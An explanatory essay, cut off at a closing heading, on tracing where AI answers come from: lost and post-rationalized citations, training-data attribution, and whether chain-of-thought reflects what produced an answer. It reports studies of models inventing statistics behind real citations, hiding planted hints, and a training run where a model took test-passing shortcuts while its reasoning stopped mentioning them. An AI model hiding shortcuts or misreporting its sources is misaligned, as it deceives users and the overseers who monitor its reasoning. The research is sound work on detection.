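Many research systems consist of several agents, each a model with its own job. Searchers collect and summarize pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A citation can get lost at any of these steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the step where a citation was lost.

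One way to trace a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support is to start with the material the orchestrator had when it wrote the sentence. If nothing there fully supports the sentence, the orchestrator made something up. If only uncited notes support it, the orchestrator should not have relied on them. If cited notes support it, the orchestrator either dropped all their citations or kept too few. If the orchestrator did nothing wrong, the same checks apply to the agent that wrote the notes, and so on back to the original web pages.

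For example, a researcher's notes might contain "14 days from delivery to tell the shop (Article 9)" and "14 more days to send the coat back (Article 14)". The orchestrator merges them into one sentence and cites only Article 9. The sentence is true and the notes gave the correct article for each deadline, but a buyer who opens the link won't find the second deadline. The method would attribute this error to the orchestrator because it kept too few citations.

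Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems, using 20 research tasks for each. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes rather than fabrications. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, failed mostly through fabrication. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

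The 84.7% figure probably overstates how error-prone the orchestrator is. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's sentences separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% and its orchestrator in only 30.9%. Much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so if both agents mishandle a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

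Models seem to make errors mainly when they combine sources. Agents that handled one document at a time were more reliable. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarized single pages, made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences, while AI-Q's searcher, which summarized all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62.0%. The two systems use different models, which may explain some of the gap, but the result is consistent with Onweller and colleagues' finding that support fell as the number of tool calls rose.

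Hirsch and colleagues then tested two repairs to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with short extracts from the cited pages. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Each raised recall from about 64.5% to just under 70%, without making the reports worse. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so some of that gain could be chance. The gain in precision from using extracts, from 87.6% to 94.1%, is stronger evidence of an improvement. The verdicts come from a model judge that agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

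### Good support from a poor source

A citation can pass every check described so far and still be a bad one. Seo and colleagues collected 11,200 questions from 28 expert forums on the Stack Exchange network and gave them to ten models with web search. They scored 761,495 citations on whether the answer reflected the source faithfully and whether that type of source was credible enough for the field, since a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They also checked whether the source's purpose fitted the question, which it usually did.

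The answers distorted the source in 30.6% of citations, and 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable type of source. For 19.8%, the type of source was the only fault, so a test that checks only whether the source supports the claim would pass nearly all of them.

Models that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to distort more of their citations. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and distorted 42.3% of its citations, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. Unsuitable sources may be harder for a reader to notice than distortions. A reader who opens a link and can't find the claim knows that something is wrong, but may feel reassured by finding it, even on a supplement seller's blog.

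All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, and readers could not tell from the answers alone how much the citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs and distorted 80% to 100% of those citations.

These scores depend on a fixed table that rates each type of source for each field. Panels of ten specialists per field checked the table, but it gives a careless blog the same rating as one by a leading cardiologist, and an outdated government page the same rating as a current one. Seo and colleagues could retrieve the pages for only about 63% of the citations. Forums often blocked their software, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher.

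Sometimes a problem with a citation can be fixed by telling the reader what the source is. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the company NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. NewsGuard found that 48.2% cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in this result. The sites may well have contained the claims, and voters could still have used them if the answers had mentioned who runs them.

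Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an AI Overview and how accurate it was, judged against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2%. One possible explanation is that Google's model sometimes writes the answer from its weights and finds pages to cite afterward.

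## Whether the cited source produced the claim

If a model writes "14 days" from its weights and then cites Article 9, the article supports the claim, but the model would have given the same answer without the article.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate a claim from sources that contribute to it. A source corroborates a claim if it supports it, and contributes to a claim if the model would have answered differently without it. If two models give the same answer, the same pages corroborate both, but different sources can have contributed to each. For example, suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". A training document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would say only "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would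 say "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length in other units. The paper applies the term "contribute" only to training documents, but one can also ask whether a model would have answered differently without a retrieved page.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page was also in the model's input and helped cause the claim. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page with that fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the page. If the model produced the answer from its training and then found a matching page, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and the reader sees the same answer and link in either case.

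### When provenance matters

Someone checking a fact can usually ignore whether the cited source produced the claim. A buyer arguing with a shop needs a legal text that states the 14-day period, and Article 9 does so however the model arrived at the number. Lawyers often know a rule by heart and look up the article only when they write the letter, and nobody calls their citations dishonest. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) goes too far in describing a page that agrees with a claim but didn't produce it as "lacking confirmatory power".

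Whether the cited source produced the claim matters more to someone fixing an error. Suppose the EU extends the period for cancelling an online purchase from 14 days to 21, and a shop updates the page its assistant reads. If the assistant was taking the number from the page, its answer will change too. If the number came from the model's weights, the assistant may keep answering "14 days" while linking to the new page, and staff who trust the citation will look for the fault in the page rather than the model.

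Whether the cited page produced the claim also affects how much independent evidence the reader has. If a model copies a number from the page, the reader has one piece of evidence. If the number came from the model's weights and the page agrees, the reader may have two, unless the model learned the number from that same page. An unfaithful citation can therefore provide more evidence than a faithful one. But a model that answers from its weights could cite the one page in five that agrees with it, and the reader wouldn't learn about the other four.

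Wallat and colleagues give the best reason for ordinary readers to care whether the cited source produced the claim. Legal and medical documents can be too difficult for readers to judge whether they support a claim, so readers may trust the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. That trust is misplaced if it didn't.

Some people need both sources that support an answer and the sources the model drew on to write it. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs local laws that corroborate the clauses, but also wants to know whether the model borrowed their wording from contracts written for another state.

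### Changing a date and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test provenance with a method called counterfactual value substitution:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, it answers 1037.
2. A program looks for a value, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips values that also appear in the question.
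3. The program replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages and their titles. Here it changes 1037 to 1866.
4. The model answers the question again. If it now answers 1866, it relied on the passages. If it still answers 1037, the number came from its weights, since the passages no longer contain it.

In this case the model still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it. When the program changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model followed the passages and answered June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was false.

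Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open models with 800 factual questions each. They discarded about a fifth of the cases because the model gave neither value. The table shows how many of the remaining claims came from the weights. Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% (6 of 498) |
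| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) |

Larger Qwen models relied on their weights more often, though the differences between the three largest could be due to chance. Llama did so about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from the weights had a citation, about the same as for other claims. All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the test covers only answers that contain a number. These figures are therefore not estimates of the rates for current chatbots.

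The rates also depend on how far the program moves the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from the weights when the program moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%.

Altering a cited page is a flawed test of whether a model relied on it, because the model may rightly reject an implausible change, such as an iPhone from 1967, even if it relied on the original page. Abbas and colleagues concede that their method partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest change comes closest to testing where a claim came from.

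In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, the largest Qwen model gave the answer in the passages but warned that it might be wrong, which was better than either expected outcome. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the false year 2029 from the passages and added that the date seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted these cases as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

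An earlier version of the test gave higher rates because the program changed dates in the body of a passage but not in its title. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, so a model that answered 2016 might have read the title. Abbas and colleagues discovered this when people who judged the answers without seeing the program's labels disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. After they corrected this, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

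### Why support checks miss these cases

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which claims came from the weights, using a model that checks whether a passage supports a claim. Given one claim from the weights and one from the passages, the checker rated the claim from the weights as less supported between 45% and 55% of the time, depending on which model had written the claims. Guessing would give 50%. Three other checkers did little better.

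In ordinary use, a model answering from its weights picks a page that agrees with its answer, so a support checker has no mismatch to detect. For example, if the model recalls 1037 from its weights and the cited page also gives 1037, even a perfect checker will approve the citation, although the answer didn't come from that page.

But it doesn't explain the result of this experiment, because the program had removed the original value from every passage. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from its weights, none of the passages it cited contained the value in its answer, so a careful person would have rejected all 35 citations. The checkers were small models that apparently miss a changed date. A better checker might have caught most of these cases, but it still couldn't show whether an answer came from the page or the weights when the two agree.

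Another method did better by comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. It ranked such pairs correctly 79% of the time on average. But at most 45% of the claims it flagged had come from the weights, because the method detects whether a model could have answered from its weights, not whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without the passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

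### Citations that follow the wording

A model can also take its answer from one page and cite another. Wallat and colleagues tested what determines a model's citations by copying short phrases from its answers into other passages and asking the questions again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered passage for the same statement in 12% of cases when that passage was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had marked as relevant but hadn't cited.

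Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

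As a control, they also ran the same passages without the copied words. When a passage was one the model had already cited for a different sentence, the model always cited it somewhere in its answer without the copied words, and did so 79% to 90% of the time with them. The high rate was therefore not evidence that the copied words had attracted the citations, so Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had copied. The table shows how often these citations moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that claim before.

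| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use passages from Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan report a rate of about one citation in seven for Qwen2.5-7B on these sets, but their counts add up to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

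The other three models are search agents that developers made from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and R-Search did measurably worse on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

The result makes sense, since an agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward even if it cites the wrong passage. However, the agents' developers had trained them to search, and Khan and Bhuyan instead gave every model five fixed passages. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own pages.

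These rates aren't comparable with those of Abbas and colleagues. In the Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in the right article both times and then attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the copied words are in the altered passage, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this more charitable reading fits.

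### What drives a citation inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether it adds a citation. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the results of internal calculations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. This technique is called activation patching. If copying one part's output changes the choice, that part helps to control it.

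The model's early layers detect that "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question. Replacing the internal signal at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing behavior, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many parts of the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one of them removed over 60% of the citing behavior, but no single part could restore most of it. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive signals, although Van Dort and Heuss had expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on it.

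They suggest that the model may choose its citations by a shortcut, in parallel with the process that produces the answer. This would fit the Ledger case, where the citation changed but the answer didn't. But they didn't map how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. Their setup also made the shortcut unusually effective, because matching the name was enough to tell the relevant document from the irrelevant one. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

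The identified parts do affect citing. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations in simple questions. On harder questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain but still a very poor result.

### Tracing a claim to training data

If an answer came from the weights, an author who wants payment for their work or a developer looking for the origin of an error might ask which training documents the model learned it from.

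*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with long or unusual wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. The process takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. For example, a user checking a sentence about the Space Needle in Seattle can open a matching document, often find the original web page, and judge whether to trust it.

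Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as support for it. A common phrase such as "14 days from delivery" may appear in thousands of documents, so removing the ten on the screen would probably not change the answer. A model can also reproduce text that it never saw in that form. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of text that models still completed after matching text was removed from the training data. One was a list of US presidents with their terms of office, which a model could continue from other things it had learned.

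A missing match doesn't rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short snippets, but in those longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), the new names broke up the matches and the true source no longer ranked first.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again, without doing the retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on an answer *q* is:

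$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

*L* is the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. The two gradients (∇) measure how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on the answer and on the example. The score is high if changes that lower one loss also lower the other. *H* corrects for how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. A positive score means that removing the example should make the answer less likely.

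The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models, and *H* is far too large to calculate exactly. Removing one document at a time can also mislead. If thousands of shop terms taught a model the 14-day period, each can have almost no influence alone even though together they explain the answer.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared an influence method with keyword search on a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact. But training the model for one more step on a passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11% if the influence method had found the passage, and 0.83% if keyword search had. Some influential passages gave only indirect clues. For a question about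 a Dutch person's native language, the top passage mentioned that the person was born in Amsterdam.

This shows that a passage can state a fact without being the one that most affects the model's prediction. It is weaker evidence about how the model originally learned the fact, since a passage from which the model has already learned the fact thoroughly might have little further effect on its prediction. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as model size and training time increased.

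A more direct test is to retrain the model without the documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on Wikipedia. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they removed the sentences that named both Paris and France. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. Of the roughly 660 facts the model trained on all the text had learned, the retrained model got 261 wrong. It still got the others right, perhaps because other text made the answers easy to guess or the filter had missed some sentences.

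They then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the facts the model had lost. For the Wikipedia model, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both parts of the fact. In a closer look at one method, 66% named only one part. Some of those may have made "Paris" a more likely answer in general, so they aren't necessarily errors. But if authors were paid for stating a fact, the payment could go to someone who had only mentioned Paris.

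Retraining also takes too much computing to be practical for everyday questions, such as where a chatbot learned about returning coats. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how small models learn grammar, and checking the results by retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time.

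## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Models give reasons as well as sources. Suppose an assistant tells a buyer, "Your coat came on 2 March and you have 14 days, so you can withdraw until 16 March." The buyer can read this as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, or as an argument that the answer is right.

An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that the stated steps helped produce the answer, whereas an argument only needs true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. If the model copied "16 March" from an earlier message and made up the sum afterward, the explanation is unfaithful, but the argument is no worse. Conversely, an assistant that wrongly counts from the day of the order, and writes that it did so, has given a faithful explanation and a bad argument.

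The buyer mostly needs the argument. The explanation matters more to a developer who wants to know why the assistant keeps getting dates wrong.

Even specialists mix faithfulness with soundness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, no important cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. The last is a standard for arguments, since a faithful explanation of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement.

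### Planting a hint

One way to test a model's explanation is to plant something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In their study, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the correct multiple-choice option in the prompt always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations defended the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

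In 2025 a team at Anthropic added hints such as "the answer is C" to prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different hint test, by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, so how often a model mentions a hint depends a good deal on the hint.

How often a model mentions a hint is also not enough to measure whether its explanations are accurate. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added a user's opinion such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". They then asked the model why it had given its verdict. In 150 cases the opinion had changed the verdict, and Qwen's explanations never mentioned this. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outside observer,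 attributed the verdict to the opinion in all 150, but also in another 150 cases where Qwen would have given the same verdict anyway. A model that always attributed its verdict to the hint would get a perfect score for mentioning hints and still be wrong half the time on a balanced set like this one.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Another test checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its full reasoning. They then cut the text off after each sentence in turn, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model answer immediately. They also collected an answer with no reasoning. The series of answers shows when the model's answer last changed.

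For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of questions. When it did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change, though the average covers four very different tasks. The table shows how often the answer changed, ignoring changes that soon reversed.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
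| Math with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

On the math problems, the models usually needed at least some of the reasoning to give their final answer. They apparently needed almost none to choose a tool from a list. Part of the gap between math and multiple choice is probably due to chance, since a model that guesses among four options will match its final answer a quarter of the time.

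Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled may still be useful, as when a person adds up a bill a second time to check the total. Datta and colleagues found that stopping when a detector inside the model signaled that the answer had settled saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, so the later text occasionally caught an error. All the models they tested are small by current standards, though the pattern also appeared on harder questions, where 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed.

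Other researchers delete or alter single steps instead. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used that step when it was present, because a model can have several ways to reach the same answer and may switch to another when one is blocked. If the answer does change, the reason may be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, not that the step mattered.

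In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the model instead of editing the text. They used a second network to break the model's internal signals into features, which they treated as concepts, and identified the ones active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared concepts made the answer much less likely, while removing random others had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. Above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect only from about 50% to 54%. Some of the concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the reasoning text.

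### Predicting what the model would do

A good explanation should let a reader predict what would have happened if things had been different. If a model chose a hotel "because it is close to the station", moving the hotel across town should change the choice. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test on this idea:

1. They collected 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and a model flagged odd behavior.
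2. An investigating model made 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collected new responses after each one.
3. Another model read the original exchange and predicted whether a given edit would change how often the behavior occurred.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were called "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

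An explanation passes if it improves the predictions in the third step. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B explained their own behavior, none of the five predicting models did better with the explanation than with the exchange alone. Three tools that read a model's internal signals didn't help either. Training the two models to give better explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about themselves that were often wrong.

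Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has more information about itself than an outsider does. They trained two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behavior and on each other's, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

Reasoning text can fail the same test. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as "a big hit". When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as random selection would. The show's fame may therefore not have affected the choice.

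(Karvonen and colleagues screened for unexpected behavior, which surely makes explanations look worse than they are on routine questions. They mention another 2026 study, of models classifying data from tables, in which the models' explanations did make their behavior easier to predict.)

### Reasoning about a source the model rejects

Reasoning text can also show what happens between reading a source and misreporting it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim. Models tend to accept one version of the claim and reject the other. The task was only to summarize the document, so a correct summary of a document claiming that 2 + 2 = 5 reports that claim.

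Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 66.7% of the rejected documents accurately when it summarized them directly, but 10.3% when it was prompted to reason first. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment, and it did the same to many documents whose claims were true.

A model judge then sorted 5,640 pieces of reasoning from three models. In 65.1% of Claude's, the model justified not reporting the claim by arguing that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure or style in its reasoning and then change the claim in the summary without warning. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned neutrally and reported the claim in 81.3% of cases.

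Zahraei and colleagues call Claude's pattern the most dangerous in practice, because such reasoning looks responsible to anyone monitoring it. But GPT-4o's pattern seems worse for a reader who wants to trace an answer. Claude's reasoning expresses distrust of the document, which gives the reader a reason to open the document and see what it claims, while GPT-4o's reasoning gives no such reason. Claude's reasoning may well have been a faithful explanation of why its summaries were bad. The study can't settle that, since the judge classified what the reasoning contained and nobody tested what caused the summaries.

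### Google's accidental penalty

If models leave things out of their reasoning, developers might want to train them to reason better, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text. A shortcut is a way to earn a good score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

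According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

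If the number of shortcuts also grew by that 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

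A model's reasoning may become misleading even if training never penalizes the reasoning for mentioning cheating. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in toy settings where researchers penalized a model only for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in its final output, and the mention disappeared from its reasoning too. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the penalty only kept the model close to its earlier version during training. The model still learned to cheat, while its reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. One possible reason is that the earlier version would have written honest-looking reasoning.

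### What unfaithful reasoning is good for

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that nobody should treat reasoning text as an explanation without further tests. They think the problem is fundamental, because a language model does many calculations in parallel, whereas its reasoning text is a single line of steps. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the size of the result from memorized patterns while others worked on the exact sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

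Their survey suggests that the warning is needed. Of 1,000 recent papers on reasoning text, 217 relied on it as an account of what the model had computed, including 14 of the 35 on medicine. (A model did the sorting from excerpts, so these figures are rough.)

Reasoning text can be informative without being complete. Someone watching for shortcuts doesn't need to know every cause of every answer. Even after Google's penalty, the model mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts. And when a problem is too hard to solve in one go, the written steps are part of the computation, which fits the high figures for math in Datta and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found that predictions about Qwen3-8B were better when the predictor could see the model's reasoning. The predictor ranked a true claim above a false one 87% of the time, compared with 81% when the model answered without reasoning,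 although the two sets of claims weren't the same.

Barez and colleagues accept much of this and recommend keeping reasoning text for communication and monitoring, so the disagreement is smaller than their paper's title suggests. Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is good evidence that the model took one, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't.

Reasoning text can also be useful purely as an argument. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then gives textbook reasons for it. A doctor can check those reasons against the patient, even though they don't explain how the model reached the diagnosis. Errors in an argument are also easier to find than errors in an account of what produced the answer. If a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then uses 13 in the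 next line, a careful reader can see the mistake. It took hundreds of new responses to establish that the first place on a list mattered more than fame.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In mathematics, an argument can get far without an explanation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, its other zeros all lie on a single line.

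The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Each step has to follow, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can therefore trace the result back to the axioms.

None of this depends on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The theorem would be just as true if Claude's reasoning text were full of dead ends, lucky guesses and false accounts of where its ideas came from.

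By comparison, in an example from Barez and colleagues, a trigonometry problem came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model worked backward from the hint and invented arithmetic to reach it. Working backward is a legitimate method that mathematicians often use, but the invented arithmetic makes the argument bad, and the kernel would have rejected it.

A person can still dispute a few things about a proof in Lean, most importantly whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it can't check that the statement is the right one. Some of Lean's conventions could mislead a reader. For example, a function must return a value for every input, so Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. The function in the Riemann hypothesis has no value at 1, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns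 it a value there and excludes that point from the formal statement of the hypothesis. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are a tiny fraction of the whole, to make sure that no such convention changes the meaning.

Someone could also object to the axioms. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, so an extra one that somebody slipped in would show up, as would a gap left to fill in later. (A few mathematicians reject some of the standard axioms, and they would reject a great deal of ordinary mathematics along with this proof.)

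The remaining risk is the checker, since a bug in its kernel could let a false step through. Checking the proof again with other software addresses this risk. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician from outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

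It is possible to check 17 million lines without understanding them. Somebody who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read them all. A reader who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the check, but it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true or whether the same ideas would work on other problems. Mathematicians care about this a lot, and it is a good reason to want shorter proofs. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. Reading it at the same pace would take about 26 days, though understanding it would take longer.

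### From proofs to coats

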